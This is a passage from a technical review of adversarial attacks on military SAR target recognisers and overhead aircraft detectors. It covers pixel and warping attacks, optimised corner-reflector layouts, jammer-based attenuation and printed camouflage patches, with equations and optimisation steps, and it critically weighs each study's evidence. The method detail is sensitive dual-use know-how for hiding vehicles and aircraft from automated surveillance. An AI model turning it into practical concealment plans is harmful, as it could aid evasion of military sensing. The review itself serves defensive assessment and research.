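Noise with the same limit as the optimised pattern is a weak control, because most of its values fall well inside the limit, while the pattern can reach the limit in every pixel. The last column gives a stricter comparison because it uses noise at 32/255, which has a typical size of 18/255, slightly more than the pattern can reach. In that comparison, optimisation clearly mattered for the first five networks. The other three did worse under the noise than under the pattern, so their high fooling rates mostly reflect sensitivity to noise of any kind.

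The average also covers large differences between vehicles. Most misclassified images were given one of a few labels, especially BMP-2 or T-72. Every network misclassified at least 86% of the 2S1 howitzer images, but five of the eight never misclassified a T-72, so an attacker trying to conceal T-72s would have gained almost nothing against those five. A sudden run of BMP-2s and T-72s in the output could also reveal the attack, and the paper warns that a universal attack may make a human operator suspicious.

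*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* also tested the effect of speckle, the grainy variation that arises when echoes from many small reflectors within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other. Adding speckle-like noise after the attack lowered the average fooling rate from 64.6% to 49.3% when pixel changes were limited to 16/255, and from 36.8% to 19.9% when they were limited to 8/255, so the fainter patterns lost a larger share of their effect.

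### Moving the image content

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping (SRAW), an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding noise. The effect is like printing the image on a rubber sheet and pulling at nine points.

The points lie at the centres of a three-by-three grid. The middle cell contains the vehicle, and the other eight contain mostly background. A thin-plate spline, a standard formula for smooth bending, works out how every other part of the image moves when the nine points do. If $\xi$ is the set of displacements and $T(x,\xi)$ the bent image, the attacker solves

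$$\max_{\xi}\;L\big(f(T(x,\xi)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\xi_{\text{vehicle}}\|\le r_v,\;\;\|\xi_{\text{background}}\|\le r_b$$

with $r_b$ larger than $r_v$. The gradient now shows which way to pull each point rather than whether to brighten a pixel. At each step SRAW averages the gradient over several warped copies and adds part of the previous steps' direction, which makes the search less erratic. The looser limit on the background exploits the reliance on clutter that Li and colleagues measured in MSTAR networks.

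SRAW's average fooling rate across the eight networks was 78.6%, compared with 74.1% for the best other attack and 73.0% for PGD. It had the highest rate on every network, but its lead was about one point or less on four of them. The iterated attacks it beat were probably not run at full strength, so the lead is weak evidence that warping is the better method.

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut PGD's fooling rate against a ResNet from 79% to 46%. It cut SRAW's only from 82% to 79%, because compression does not move the content that SRAW displaces back into place. A system that relies on filtering out fine noise would therefore have little protection against SRAW.

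All these tests used MSTAR, where every vehicle sits in the centre of the image. Zhang and colleagues split the images at random, so the training and test sets contain near-identical views of the same vehicle on the same ground. SRAW may therefore be less effective against a network trained on varied terrain. Zhang and colleagues expect it to work best where the vehicle can be clearly separated from the background.

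### Weak or visible

Zhang and colleagues argue that radar images contain so little structure that an effective change tends to be visible. Much of a typical image is dark or nearly uniform, and speckle grows in proportion to local brightness. Bright, grainy grass can hide a change of eight grey levels, but in a radar shadow with an average level of 10, the same change nearly doubles a pixel's value.

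Detectors are also vulnerable. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) subtract an optimised pattern from the ship's own brightness instead of pasting on a patch, which they note looks out of place on a radar target. In a white-box test on 100 images, the attack raised the share of ships the detector missed from 4% to 41%. It also raised false alarms from about one in every 23 images to one per image, which an operator might notice before the missing ships. They tested the attack only by editing images, despite the words "Physically Realizable" in the title.

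Not every attack faces this dilemma. Ye and colleagues needed pixel changes of less than 3/255, and Peng, Peng and colleagues found images altered by 16/255 hard to pick out without the originals beside them. How visible an attack has to be depends on the network as well as the image, since a fragile network can be fooled by changes too small to notice.

Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, use optimisation to balance two conflicting goals, lowering the classifier's accuracy and keeping the altered image close to the original. They measure closeness by LPIPS, a score that compares two images through the internal responses of a neural network and is 0 for identical images. No setting is best for both goals, so they use an algorithm to search for Pareto-optimal settings, where improving on one goal would mean doing worse on the other. They then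 run YOLOv10, an object detector, on the resulting images to find the point at which the disturbance becomes detectable, and use that point to choose the setting.

At the chosen setting, LPIPS was 0.407, the perturbation factor was 0.031 (about 8/255) and the classifier's accuracy was 28.81%. Without this compromise, average accuracy was 8.96% in tests of the attack across several networks. The two figures come from different tests, so the 20-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much less effective the attack becomes when it preserves image fidelity.

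The compromise also does not look especially faithful to the original image, since its score of 0.407 is ordinary for an attack that makes no special effort to stay hidden. On the same measure, SRAW scored 0.293, and the existing attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 0.344 and 0.472. Preprocessing can shift these scores, so small differences between the papers mean little.

Support for the claim that SRAW's changes are hard to see depends on the measure. Of the nine attacks, SRAW had the best LPIPS and the best structural similarity, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical. It came fifth on pixel-by-pixel error, as expected, because shifting speckle by a pixel changes many values but leaves the texture much the same. These measures were designed for ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether a trained radar analyst would notice the changes.

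Radar operators probably depend on software, so a visible disturbance matters less in a radar image than in a photograph. It still matters where an analyst checks a target before anyone acts on it. Software can also do this check, as YOLOv10 did for Su and colleagues, and it can catch a disturbance that doesn't look strange to a person. An attacker therefore has more reason to worry about automated checks than about human ones.

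### Access to the image file

An attacker who can change only what is on the ground cannot carry out any of these attacks. Ruan and colleagues divide radar imaging into six stages, from transmitting the signal to the finished image, and place digital attacks only at the last. An object on the ground changes the echo much earlier, and that change then passes through all the later processing. A metal reflector adds a bright point with some spread around it, but it can't raise one chosen pixel by three grey levels and lower its neighbour by three, over thousands of pixels. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) therefore reserves "physical attack" for changes that still work after the victim's own sensor has imaged them.

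Even an attacker with access to the file can fail. *ULAN* (2022) reports that attacks easily fail when the recogniser does not receive the whole perturbation, which could happen if the software crops the image differently than the attacker expected.

An intruder could change the pixels through a compromised data link if recognition happens after the image crosses it. *ARMOR* describes two common arrangements, in which the recogniser runs either on the aircraft or satellite or in a data centre. If it runs on board, the intruder would have to break into the platform itself. If it runs in a data centre, the intruder could add a perturbation before recognition by altering the image in transit or in the centre's storage. A universal pattern suits this best because the intruder could compute it beforehand and would need only to add it to each image, whereas SRAW has to run an optimisation for every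 image.

Adding a perturbation keeps the stream of images looking normal, unlike deleting images. But working cryptographic authentication of the data exposes an altered pixel as readily as a substituted image, regardless of the recogniser's weaknesses. None of the experiments above includes a data link, so their success rates apply only once the intruder has defeated that protection.

Digital attacks are more useful to the defender, as stress tests. *ARMOR* defines robustness as accuracy under PGD, here with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255. Three MSTAR networks that had trained on attacked images scored as follows:

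| Network | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% |

The network that was most accurate on clean images lost the most accuracy under attack, 22 points, so a buyer who compared only clean accuracy would have passed over the more robust Two-Stream. The right-hand figures are upper limits, because a better attack within the same pixel limit could lower them. They also apply only to small changes spread over the image. A bright reflector changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so a good score on this test doesn't show that a network can withstand one.

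## Attacks that place reflectors around a radar target

An attacker who cannot alter the image file can still change the scene that the radar images. Most studies of such attacks on radar use corner reflectors, which are cheap, need no power and return a strong echo over a wide range of directions. Every result so far comes from simulation, so its value depends on how accurately the simulation models the signal from the reflector to the finished image.

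### The strength of a small reflector

Radar engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, the frontal area of a large metal sphere that would return the same power. A flat metal plate of area $A$ that squarely faces the radar has a cross-section of $4\pi A^2/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. If the plate tilts by a few degrees, most of the echo goes elsewhere. A corner reflector avoids this problem because a wave that bounces off all three plates leaves in the direction it came from. Viewed along its axis, a reflector made of three square plates of side $a$ has the outline of a regular hexagon with area $\sqrt3\,a^2$, and it returns as much power as a flat plate of that area:

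$$\sigma_{\max}=\frac{4\pi(\sqrt3\,a^2)^2}{\lambda^2}=\frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

Lemeire and colleagues simulate reflectors with 0.3 m plates at 9.6 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.12 cm. The peak cross-section is about 310 m², the same as that of a metal sphere 20 m across. For comparison, assume an illustrative cross-section for grass of 0.05 m² per square metre of ground. A patch 0.3 m square would then have a cross-section of 0.0045 m², and the reflector's peak echo would be nearly 70,000 times stronger.

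The peak scales with the fourth power of $a$, so halving the plate size to 15 cm cuts it to about 20 m². The echo also weakens as the radar moves off the reflector's axis. One reflector gives a strong return over about 90° of azimuth, so covering the full circle takes at least four.

### From echo to image

The radar sends pulses whose frequency changes steadily. Lemeire and colleagues calculate the reflector's echo by adding up the signals that return along fifteen routes: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. This is the best-supported part of their simulation, because earlier work found that the method closely matched measurements of real reflectors.

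The software matches each echo against the transmitted pulse to compress it into a short spike, which sharpens the distance measurement. It then uses changes in phase, which are $4\pi/\lambda$ radians per metre of distance, to locate the reflector along the flight path. Each pixel in the resulting complex image has a strength and a phase. The recogniser normally receives only the strength, in which the reflector appears as a bright point with faint side lobes.

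Adding a simulated image of the reflectors to a real image of the vehicle is valid when both are complex images, because every processing step that produces them is linear. The complex image of the whole scene then equals the sum of the complex images of its parts, provided that no object blocks or redirects another's echo.

The last step, keeping only the strength, is not linear. If $v$ and $r$ are the complex values of the vehicle and the reflector in one pixel, and $\psi$ is the phase difference between them, the true strength is

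$$|v+r|=\sqrt{|v|^2+|r|^2+2|v||r|\cos\psi}$$

With $|v|=1$ and $|r|=0.5$, the pixel can have any value from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on $\psi$, but adding the finished images always gives 1.5. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* adds finished images and justifies this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, which applies only to the complex images. Lemeire and colleagues appear to make the same approximation.

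It matters little on dark grass, where the reflector's echo dominates the pixel, but more when the reflector lies on a bright part of the vehicle. Moving the reflector 8 mm (a quarter of a wavelength) towards the radar reverses the phase of its echo, so a point that the simulation brightens could be darker in reality.

### Scatterers in places that return no echo

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples* (2022) introduced SMGAA, an attack that adds a few simulated scatterers to an image instead of changing its pixels freely. Seven numbers describe each scatterer, including its strength, position, length and orientation, and an optimiser adjusts them to raise the classifier's loss. On 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had recognised, the average fooling rate was 53.7% with one scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. The attacker knew the network and optimised the scatterers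 separately for each image, so they were fitted to one known viewing direction.

Filtering weakens this attack much less than most pixel attacks. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut the rate for one scatterer from 53.7% to 40.1%, and the rate for an iterated pixel attack with a comparable average change from 42.4% to 3.1%. The vehicle's own echoes also appear as bright points, so a filter strong enough to erase the scatterer would probably erase much of the vehicle too.

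The headline rates don't show how well corner reflectors alone would work, because SMGAA could choose among eight kinds of scatterer, some of which stretch across several pixels. In a smaller test that allowed one kind at a time, the extended kinds fooled the networks 57.5% of the time on average. The point-like kinds, which include the corner reflector, averaged only about 22% with a single scatterer.

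Position also made a large difference. The average rate was 45.6% when the search for one scatterer began on the vehicle or in its shadow, and 20.9% when it began on the surrounding ground. But many of the most effective positions SMGAA found were in the shadow, where a real reflector would have no effect because no radar pulse reaches it.

*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), which has co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, requires every scatterer to lie on the vehicle. The scatterers therefore avoid the shadow, their positions would not depend on where it fell, and they would travel with the vehicle. The optimisation rewards each scatterer on the vehicle, and the reward drops steeply beyond the vehicle's edge, which pulls stray scatterers back.

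They compared the two attacks on 100 images and nine networks, and before scoring they deleted any scatterer that lay off the vehicle. Their attack did significantly better, though they show the rates only in a bar chart. The comparison favours their method because SMGAA's optimisation did not account for the deletions. Both attacks assume a stationary vehicle and a fixed viewing direction.

SMGAA also exposed a weakness in the many systems that divide each radar image by its brightest pixel, which lets one very bright object darken everything else. SMGAA normally kept each scatterer no brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle. In a test on 100 images, raising that limit by 0.5 dB, or about 6% in pixel value, increased the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 69.0%. Some of that gain would probably disappear against a recogniser with a fixed brightness scale, so an assessor would need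 to know how a fielded system scales its images.

### Ray-traced vehicles

Adding two images leaves out the shadows that objects cast on each other and the signals that bounce between them. A group at Central South University in China included both by replacing the real vehicle image with a computer model made of thousands of small surfaces. Their simulator, RaySAR, traces rays as they bounce between the surfaces and builds a radar image from the rays that return.

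Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, changed how strongly each surface reflects instead of adding reflectors. The simulator, RaySAR, provides no gradient, so they estimated one by changing a batch of surfaces slightly, simulating the images again and measuring the change in loss. They optimised one set of surface properties for views 10° apart in azimuth, then tested it at 1° intervals. For a simulated T-72, the attack's success rate averaged 84.17% across ten networks in the best 60° sector and 48.00% in the worst.

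Results varied even more between vehicles. Against a ResNet50, the attack succeeded in every view of the BRDM-2 and in none of the BTR-60. Random changes to the surfaces left accuracy between 89% and 100%, so optimisation mattered for the vehicles on which the attack worked. But Cui and colleagues trained and tested the networks on images from the same simulated set, with views 1° apart. The networks scored 100% before the attack, which suggests the task was easy. Nobody knows whether networks trained on measured images would fail in the same way.

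Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-PATT*, split the attack into two stages. They first used gradients to adjust the brightness of individual echo points, then looked for surface properties that would produce those changes when RaySAR re-rendered the vehicle. They tested the attack against six networks, using models of a car, a jeep and a van. Average fooling rates ranged from 77.14% for the jeep to 99.02% for the car after the first stage, and from 67.02% to 97.87% after the second.

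The paper describes the second set of rates as results "in the physical world", but they too come from the simulator. The rates fell most between the two stages for the van, whose altered surfaces are large, because one surface can cover several echo points to which the optimiser had assigned different changes. A crew working on a real vehicle could treat only fairly large areas, so the same problem would be worse. Luo and colleagues suggest making the changes with absorbers and reflectors, but they model neither.

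The training set combined the three simulated vehicles with ten classes of measured MSTAR images, so a network could learn to tell simulated images from measured ones without learning much about the vehicles' shapes. The attack may have disturbed the cues that separate the two kinds of image, rather than any feature a fielded recogniser would use.

Ruan and colleagues report a test closer to the original idea of putting reflectors beside a vehicle. Adding corner reflectors to a T-72 scene caused misclassification only 12.2% of the time, but altering the reflectors' surface properties raised this to as much as 85.6%.

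RaySAR also approximates radar echoes with formulas developed for light, a weakness that the reflector model of Lemeire and colleagues avoids. Lemeire and colleagues calculate the reflector's echo from electromagnetic theory and use measured images of vehicles, but they ignore interactions between the reflector and the vehicle, so neither approach models both the waves and the interactions realistically.

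### When the attacker does not know the viewing direction

An attacker on the ground rarely knows exactly where a radar will look from. Lemeire and colleagues built their attack, SAIPAS, around this problem. For a layout of reflectors $\Theta$, they solve

$$\max_{\Theta}\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}L\big(f(x_n+R_n(\Theta)),\,y\big)$$

where $x_n$ is the clean image from direction $n$ and $R_n(\Theta)$ is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction. Averaging the loss over many directions favours a layout that works reasonably well from all of them over one that works perfectly from a single direction.

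With four reflectors the layout has 13 variables: two position coordinates and a tilt for each reflector, and one azimuth that sets the heading of all four, because the headings stay 90° apart. A genetic algorithm searches for good values. It tests 40 layouts at a time, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this for 60 rounds. The main results against AConvNet, with the network's parameters known, were:

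| What the attacker knows of the viewing direction | Reflectors | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact direction | One, optimised | 99.2% |
| Direction to within 45° | One, optimised | 47.3% |
| Nothing | Three, optimised | 40.7% |
| Nothing | Four, optimised | 69.1% |
| Nothing | Four, random | 7.4% |
| Nothing | Eight, optimised | 82.2% |

The 99.2% is a best case because it is the highest rate Lemeire and colleagues reached, and because they tested each layout on the image they had used to optimise it. Earlier scatterer attacks such as SMGAA also worked from a single known direction, so only this row is comparable with them. The drop to 47.3% shows how much such results depend on knowing the direction. In that test, the attacker pointed one reflector in the expected direction and chose its position from one image, but the radar then viewed the target from up to 45° away in azimuth or incidence.

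Four reflectors cover the full circle, but generally only one is visible from any given azimuth, so the 69.1% success rate comes mostly from a single bright point per image. With eight reflectors, at least two are always visible. Three reflectors leave a quarter of the circle uncovered, and the attack cannot succeed there because the image does not change. Their overall success rate of 40.7% therefore implies about 54% in the other three quarters, still well below the 69.1% for four.

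The rate fell in two further tests that changed the search. When the optimiser could choose each heading freely, the rate fell from 69.1% to 47.3% (the match with the figure in the table is a coincidence), because the search became harder and could leave gaps in coverage. When the optimiser had images only every 90° instead of every 10°, the rate fell to 37.0%.

The random layouts are a useful control, but a weaker one than they look, because each reflector's tilt was random as well as its position. If the tilts were spread evenly over the permitted range of 0° to 90°, then by the paper's own formula about 44% of the reflectors would return almost nothing to a radar at 75° incidence. Allowing for those would raise the control from 7.4% to roughly 13%, and some of the remaining reflectors would still be dimmer than the optimised ones. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points is probably too large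 for brightness alone to explain. A better control would keep the optimised tilts and headings and randomise only the positions.

The attacker also needs more information than "unknown direction" suggests. Lemeire and colleagues optimised the layout on images taken about every 10° around the vehicle, then tested it on the images in between, which showed the same vehicle on the same ground and were taken by the same radar. A real attacker would need a similar set of images of their own parked vehicle, or a simulator good enough to replace them.

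The test also does not cover every direction from which a radar might look. Lemeire and colleagues tried to fool the classifier from any incidence angle between 0° and 90°, but seven of the MSTAR vehicles have images at only 73° and 75°, so the results for those vehicles provide almost no evidence that the attack works when the incidence angle is unknown.

### What the simulation leaves out

Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation ignores shadowing and may therefore exaggerate the reflectors' coverage. The exaggeration could be large at the angles they used most. At 75° incidence, a vehicle 2.3 m high casts a shadow about 8.6 m long. A reflector on the ground in that shadow would return little or nothing, but the simulation includes its return at full strength. The optimiser can place reflectors anywhere in the scene, including where the vehicle would block them from some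 of the directions they are meant to cover.

Height causes a related error. The layout gives each reflector only two position coordinates, so the simulation seems to treat them all as lying at ground level. In a radar image, a raised object appears closer to the radar than it is. A reflector on a roof 2 m high would shift by about 0.5 m along the ground at 75° incidence and by 2 m at 45°. SMGAA's scatterers lost effectiveness faster when shifted in this direction, towards or away from the radar, than when shifted sideways.

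The simulation also leaves out waves that bounce between the reflector and the hull. These would add bright points or blur existing ones, at positions that change with the viewing direction. The layout was optimised without these effects, and the large gap between optimised and random layouts suggests that they would more often weaken the attack than strengthen it. The omission doesn't necessarily favour the attacker, though, because extra points might confuse a classifier further.

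Lemeire and colleagues also had to assume the reflector's brightness. MSTAR pixel values have no absolute scale, so they could not convert 310 m² into a pixel value. They set the reflector's peak at half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest points, but a real reflector might be considerably brighter or dimmer than that beside a given vehicle. In the SMGAA experiments, making an optimised scatterer much brighter or much dimmer without optimising it again lowered the fooling rate.

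Lemeire and colleagues also assume that the crew places every reflector at exactly the right position and angle, and they do not report how small errors affect the fooling rate. SMGAA's scatterers tolerated small shifts, but its simulation added finished images, so it ignored the phase reversal that an 8 mm movement can cause. The optimiser also doesn't check whether a position would block a hatch, a sight or a moving part.

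The layout also assumes a parked vehicle. Any reflectors on the ground stay behind when the vehicle drives away, and the crew would have to set them up again at the next stop. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring scatterers to be on the vehicle, but that leaves fewer positions to choose from. They tested only stationary vehicles, so their results don't cover images blurred by motion.

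Finally, the attacker is assumed to know the radar's technical specifications. Lemeire and colleagues took the frequency, bandwidth and polarisation from the MSTAR files, but had to estimate the pulse length and the aircraft's speed from similar radars. Some errors, such as those in frequency or resolution, would matter more than others. According to the cross-section formula, a reflector's peak radar cross-section at 5.4 GHz, a common frequency for radar satellites, is less than a third of its X-band value. A radar with coarser resolution would also spread the reflector's echo over a larger area of ground.

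### Cancelling an echo instead of adding one

The attenuation patch that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026 dims a ship instead of adding a bright point as a reflector would. Their optimiser ties the pattern's average strength to the ship's brightness and clips extreme values so the result still looks like a radar target. They propose that a jammer could produce the effect by transmitting a signal that combines with the ship's echo before the radar forms its image.

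Darkening a pixel with a jammer would be much harder than placing a reflector, because the jammer's signal has to arrive out of phase with the echo. An unrelated signal would on average make the pixel brighter. Even with ideal jammer power, halving the strength of an echo would require a phase error of no more than 30°, which is about 1.3 mm in distance at the wavelength of the MSTAR radar. The jammer would have to maintain this accuracy for many separate parts of a ship while the ship rolled. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for combining the two signals but do not test it.

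Their comparison with other patches is also uneven, because they used each ship's true position to place their own patch but placed the alternatives at random. This would favour their patch even if its pattern were no better. The attenuation patch lowered the detector's mean average precision from 97.9% (96.7% in the paper's text) to 37.2%, while the best alternative lowered it to 64.0%. They did not test uniform dimming of the same average strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern and how much from making the ship fainter.

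### The missing field test

The 2022 SMGAA paper describes plans to validate the attack in the real world. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. If correct, this rules out published tests in a laboratory chamber or outdoors as well as in flight. A 2024 survey by Ruan and colleagues, published in a Chinese radar journal, discusses physical implementation as a future prospect and classifies both SMGAA and the attack by Ye and colleagues as "pseudo-physical".

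These statements are good evidence that no public demonstration was well known, but the researchers may have missed one, particularly in Chinese-language work. The statements also don't cover classified trials. A defender should therefore treat the attack as publicly undemonstrated, though someone may have tried it.

Engineers routinely put corner reflectors on the ground to calibrate imaging radars, and the reflectors appear as bright points, as theory predicts, so this part of the attack needs no further demonstration. But nobody has shown publicly that a layout optimised in simulation still fools a recogniser when a real radar images it beside a real vehicle. Testing this would take flights over the same parked vehicle with the optimised layout, with the same reflectors in random positions, and with no reflectors.

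## Printed patterns that hide aircraft from overhead detectors

Testing an attack on an overhead camera requires little more than a printer and a second camera, whereas testing a radar attack requires an airborne radar. Researchers have therefore taken tests of optical patches further than tests of radar attacks, by photographing printed patterns. For aircraft, however, they have tested patches only on scale models or by pasting them into image files.

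### How a patch is optimised

To make a patch, the optimiser usually starts from a random pattern and repeats four steps:

1. Change the patch's scale, rotation, brightness and contrast at random, and add some noise.
2. Paste the result onto or beside each aircraft in a batch of overhead images.
3. Run the detector on those images and calculate a loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels, and adjust them to lower it.

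Woo and Lee, who used the method on cars, write the loss for image $i$ as

$$L_i(P)=\max(S_i)+\delta\cdot\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\gamma\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

Here $P$ is the patch and $S_i$ is the set of objectness scores the detector gives the patched image. The first term is the highest of those scores. If three aircraft score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the gradient comes only from the first until its score drops below 0.8, and then from the second. All three carry the same patch, so a change that lowers one score often lowers the others too.

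NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. It adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(P)=\sum_{i,j}\min_{c\in C}|p_{i,j}-c|$$

The set is usually a generic palette. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, object that it isn't normally based on measurements of the printer used, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the printer can reproduce the patch faithfully.

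TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P)=\sum_{k}\sqrt{h_k^2+v_k^2}$$

Here $h_k$ and $v_k$ are the differences in value between pixel $k$ and its neighbours to the right and below.

The total variation penalty favours broad blotches over fine speckle. In a single row of pixels, the values 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 have a total variation of 1. A distant camera averages the first row to grey but may still record the two halves of the second.

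Woo and Lee set $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=2.5$. The three terms have different scales, so these weights don't show which term matters most.

The random changes in the first step are there because the attacker can't control how the patch will look in the final image. Writing $t$ for one random combination of changes, the optimiser looks for

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_t\big[L_i(t(P))\big]$$

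where the expectation is an average over many draws of $t$, and the two penalties apply to the unaltered patch. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. It is the same idea as averaging over viewing directions in the radar attack of Lemeire and colleagues. Rotation has a visible effect on the result: an overhead image has no fixed "up", and patches optimised over all 360° come out mostly as rings and discs.

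This training prepares a patch only for the changes it simulates. A digitally pasted patch keeps its colours even when the scene is dim or hazy, whereas a printed one would not. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* argues that this mismatch can push the optimiser in the wrong direction, and proposes matching the patch to its surroundings during training. The tests of that idea used rendered 3-D scenes.

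### The first patches for aircraft

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) was one of the earliest attempts to hide aircraft in this way. Most of the team worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, or for the Dutch defence ministry. They attacked YOLOv2 on DOTA, a public set of about 2,800 satellite and Google Earth images, cut into 1,024-by-1,024-pixel tiles. They optimised each patch on 2,200 tiles containing aircraft and tested it on 850 others. They used the detector's own output on the clean tiles as ground truth, so average precision (AP) without a patch was 100% by definition.

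They also repeated each test with a patch of random noise:

| Patch | Width and height, relative to the aircraft's box | AP with noise | AP with optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch reduced AP the most, but random noise of the same size halved AP while covering only 4% of the box, so this version of YOLOv2 was evidently sensitive to anything laid across the middle of an aircraft. The small patch is better evidence of an adversarial effect, because noise of that size did little harm and optimising the pattern lowered AP by another 56 points.

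Two small patches worked no better than one patch of about the same total area. A less colourful patch, meant to be harder for people to notice, lost much of its effect. A pattern that Adhikari and colleagues optimised for the large size but tested at the small size lowered AP by only 23.6 points more than noise did. An attacker who prints a pattern at half its intended size could therefore lose about half the benefit.

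These attacks were all digital. Adhikari and colleagues say they had not tried a printed patch on a real aircraft, but expected a similar effect because of the random changes in training. Their test used pasted patches, which are always flat, so it could not reveal the difficulty of fitting a printed patch to an aircraft. If an aircraft's box is 40 m square, the large patch is 8 m across and the small one 4 m. An airliner of that size has a fuselage about 4 m wide, so even the small patch would curve down both sides, and the large one would hang in the air or lie partly on the wings. Shrestha and colleagues make the same criticism of patches for vehicles, and in their own work they require the patch to fit on a single flat panel.

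### Ten detectors and one headline figure

In 2022, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* extended the test to ten detectors. Its attack, AP-PA (adaptive-patch-based physical attack), resizes the patch to suit each aircraft and replaces the highest objectness score in the loss with the mean score of all detected objects. The detectors trained on DOTA, and the patches on RSOD, another public set of overhead images. The table shows AP when the attacker knew the detector, again with the clean output counted as 100%:

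| Detector | Noise on the aircraft | Optimised patch on the aircraft | Optimised patch beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 60.7% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.4% | 73.5% | 55.2% |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7% | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
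| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 87.86 points, is the YOLOv2 result measured against noise. The median drop across the ten detectors is 28 points. YOLOv2 dates from 2016 and was already by far the weakest of the ten. Adhikari and colleagues attacked only YOLOv2, so their figures are a poor guide to how newer detectors would perform under attack.

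Placing the patch beside the aircraft instead of on it made the attack more effective against seven of the ten detectors. YOLOv2 was not one of them, and Adhikari and colleagues had also found the patch weaker against YOLOv2 in that position. The benchmark has no control with a noise patch beside the aircraft. This probably matters little for YOLOv2, because noise there left AP at 99% in the 2020 study, but nobody checked the other nine detectors.

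Minimising the mean score instead of the maximum brought a modest gain. AP-PA, which uses the mean, beat a 2019 method by Thys and colleagues, which uses the maximum and on which most of these attacks are based. It did better on eight of the ten detectors, usually by 2 to 4 points. The optimiser seems to have failed on YOLOv5n, one of the exceptions. Seven of the patches made for other detectors fooled YOLOv5n better than its own patch did, so 83.9% overstates how well that model resists attack.

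The benchmark also reports two physical tests. In the first, the researchers photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in existing images. This accounts for colour errors from the printer and camera but not for conditions in the scene. In the second, they photographed model aircraft with patches from several angles and distances. The paper presents the results as example pictures and reports that the attack worked on most targets. It does not name the camera or give the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

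### Changing the ground around the aircraft

The same group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China then moved the pattern from the aircraft to the ground around it in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They started from maps of the pixels that most influence a detector, which showed that detectors respond to the area around an aircraft as well as to the aircraft itself. A pattern on the ground can be much larger than a patch on the fuselage, can touch the aircraft on every side, and doesn't have to be attached to it.

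*CBA*, a longer journal paper by Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), describes the method in full. The researchers photographed a model aircraft on a black backdrop and used software to cut out its outline. The optimiser could change only the pixels outside that outline. Real aircraft differ in shape, so a pattern cut to fit one would partly cover another. The researchers therefore pasted the model aircraft and its pattern beside the real aircraft in each training image. The loss was the mean objectness of everything the detector found, so the optimiser trained the pattern to suppress detection of both the model aircraft inside it and the real aircraft next to it.

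For the physical test they stood 18 model aircraft on printed patterns. The conference paper reports the mean confidence over the 18 when the attacker knew the detector:

| Detector | No patch | AP-PA patch on the aircraft | Pattern on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.904 | 0.704 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.022 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.894 | 0.000 |

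The averages count a missed aircraft as zero, and the journal paper gives the detection threshold as 0.2. Some results were more uneven than the averages suggest. With Faster R-CNN, 11 of the 18 aircraft went undetected and three scored about 0.3, but the other four still scored above 0.9.

The journal paper extended the test to 20 detectors, and at least ten of them found none of the aircraft. For the four detectors above, its scores under attack repeat those in the conference paper for each aircraft, so it is not an independent trial. Patterns also worked against detectors they had not been optimised on, often nearly as well.

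These are the strongest physical results for aircraft, and the effect is too large to be due to chance. But several features of the test limit what we can conclude from them.

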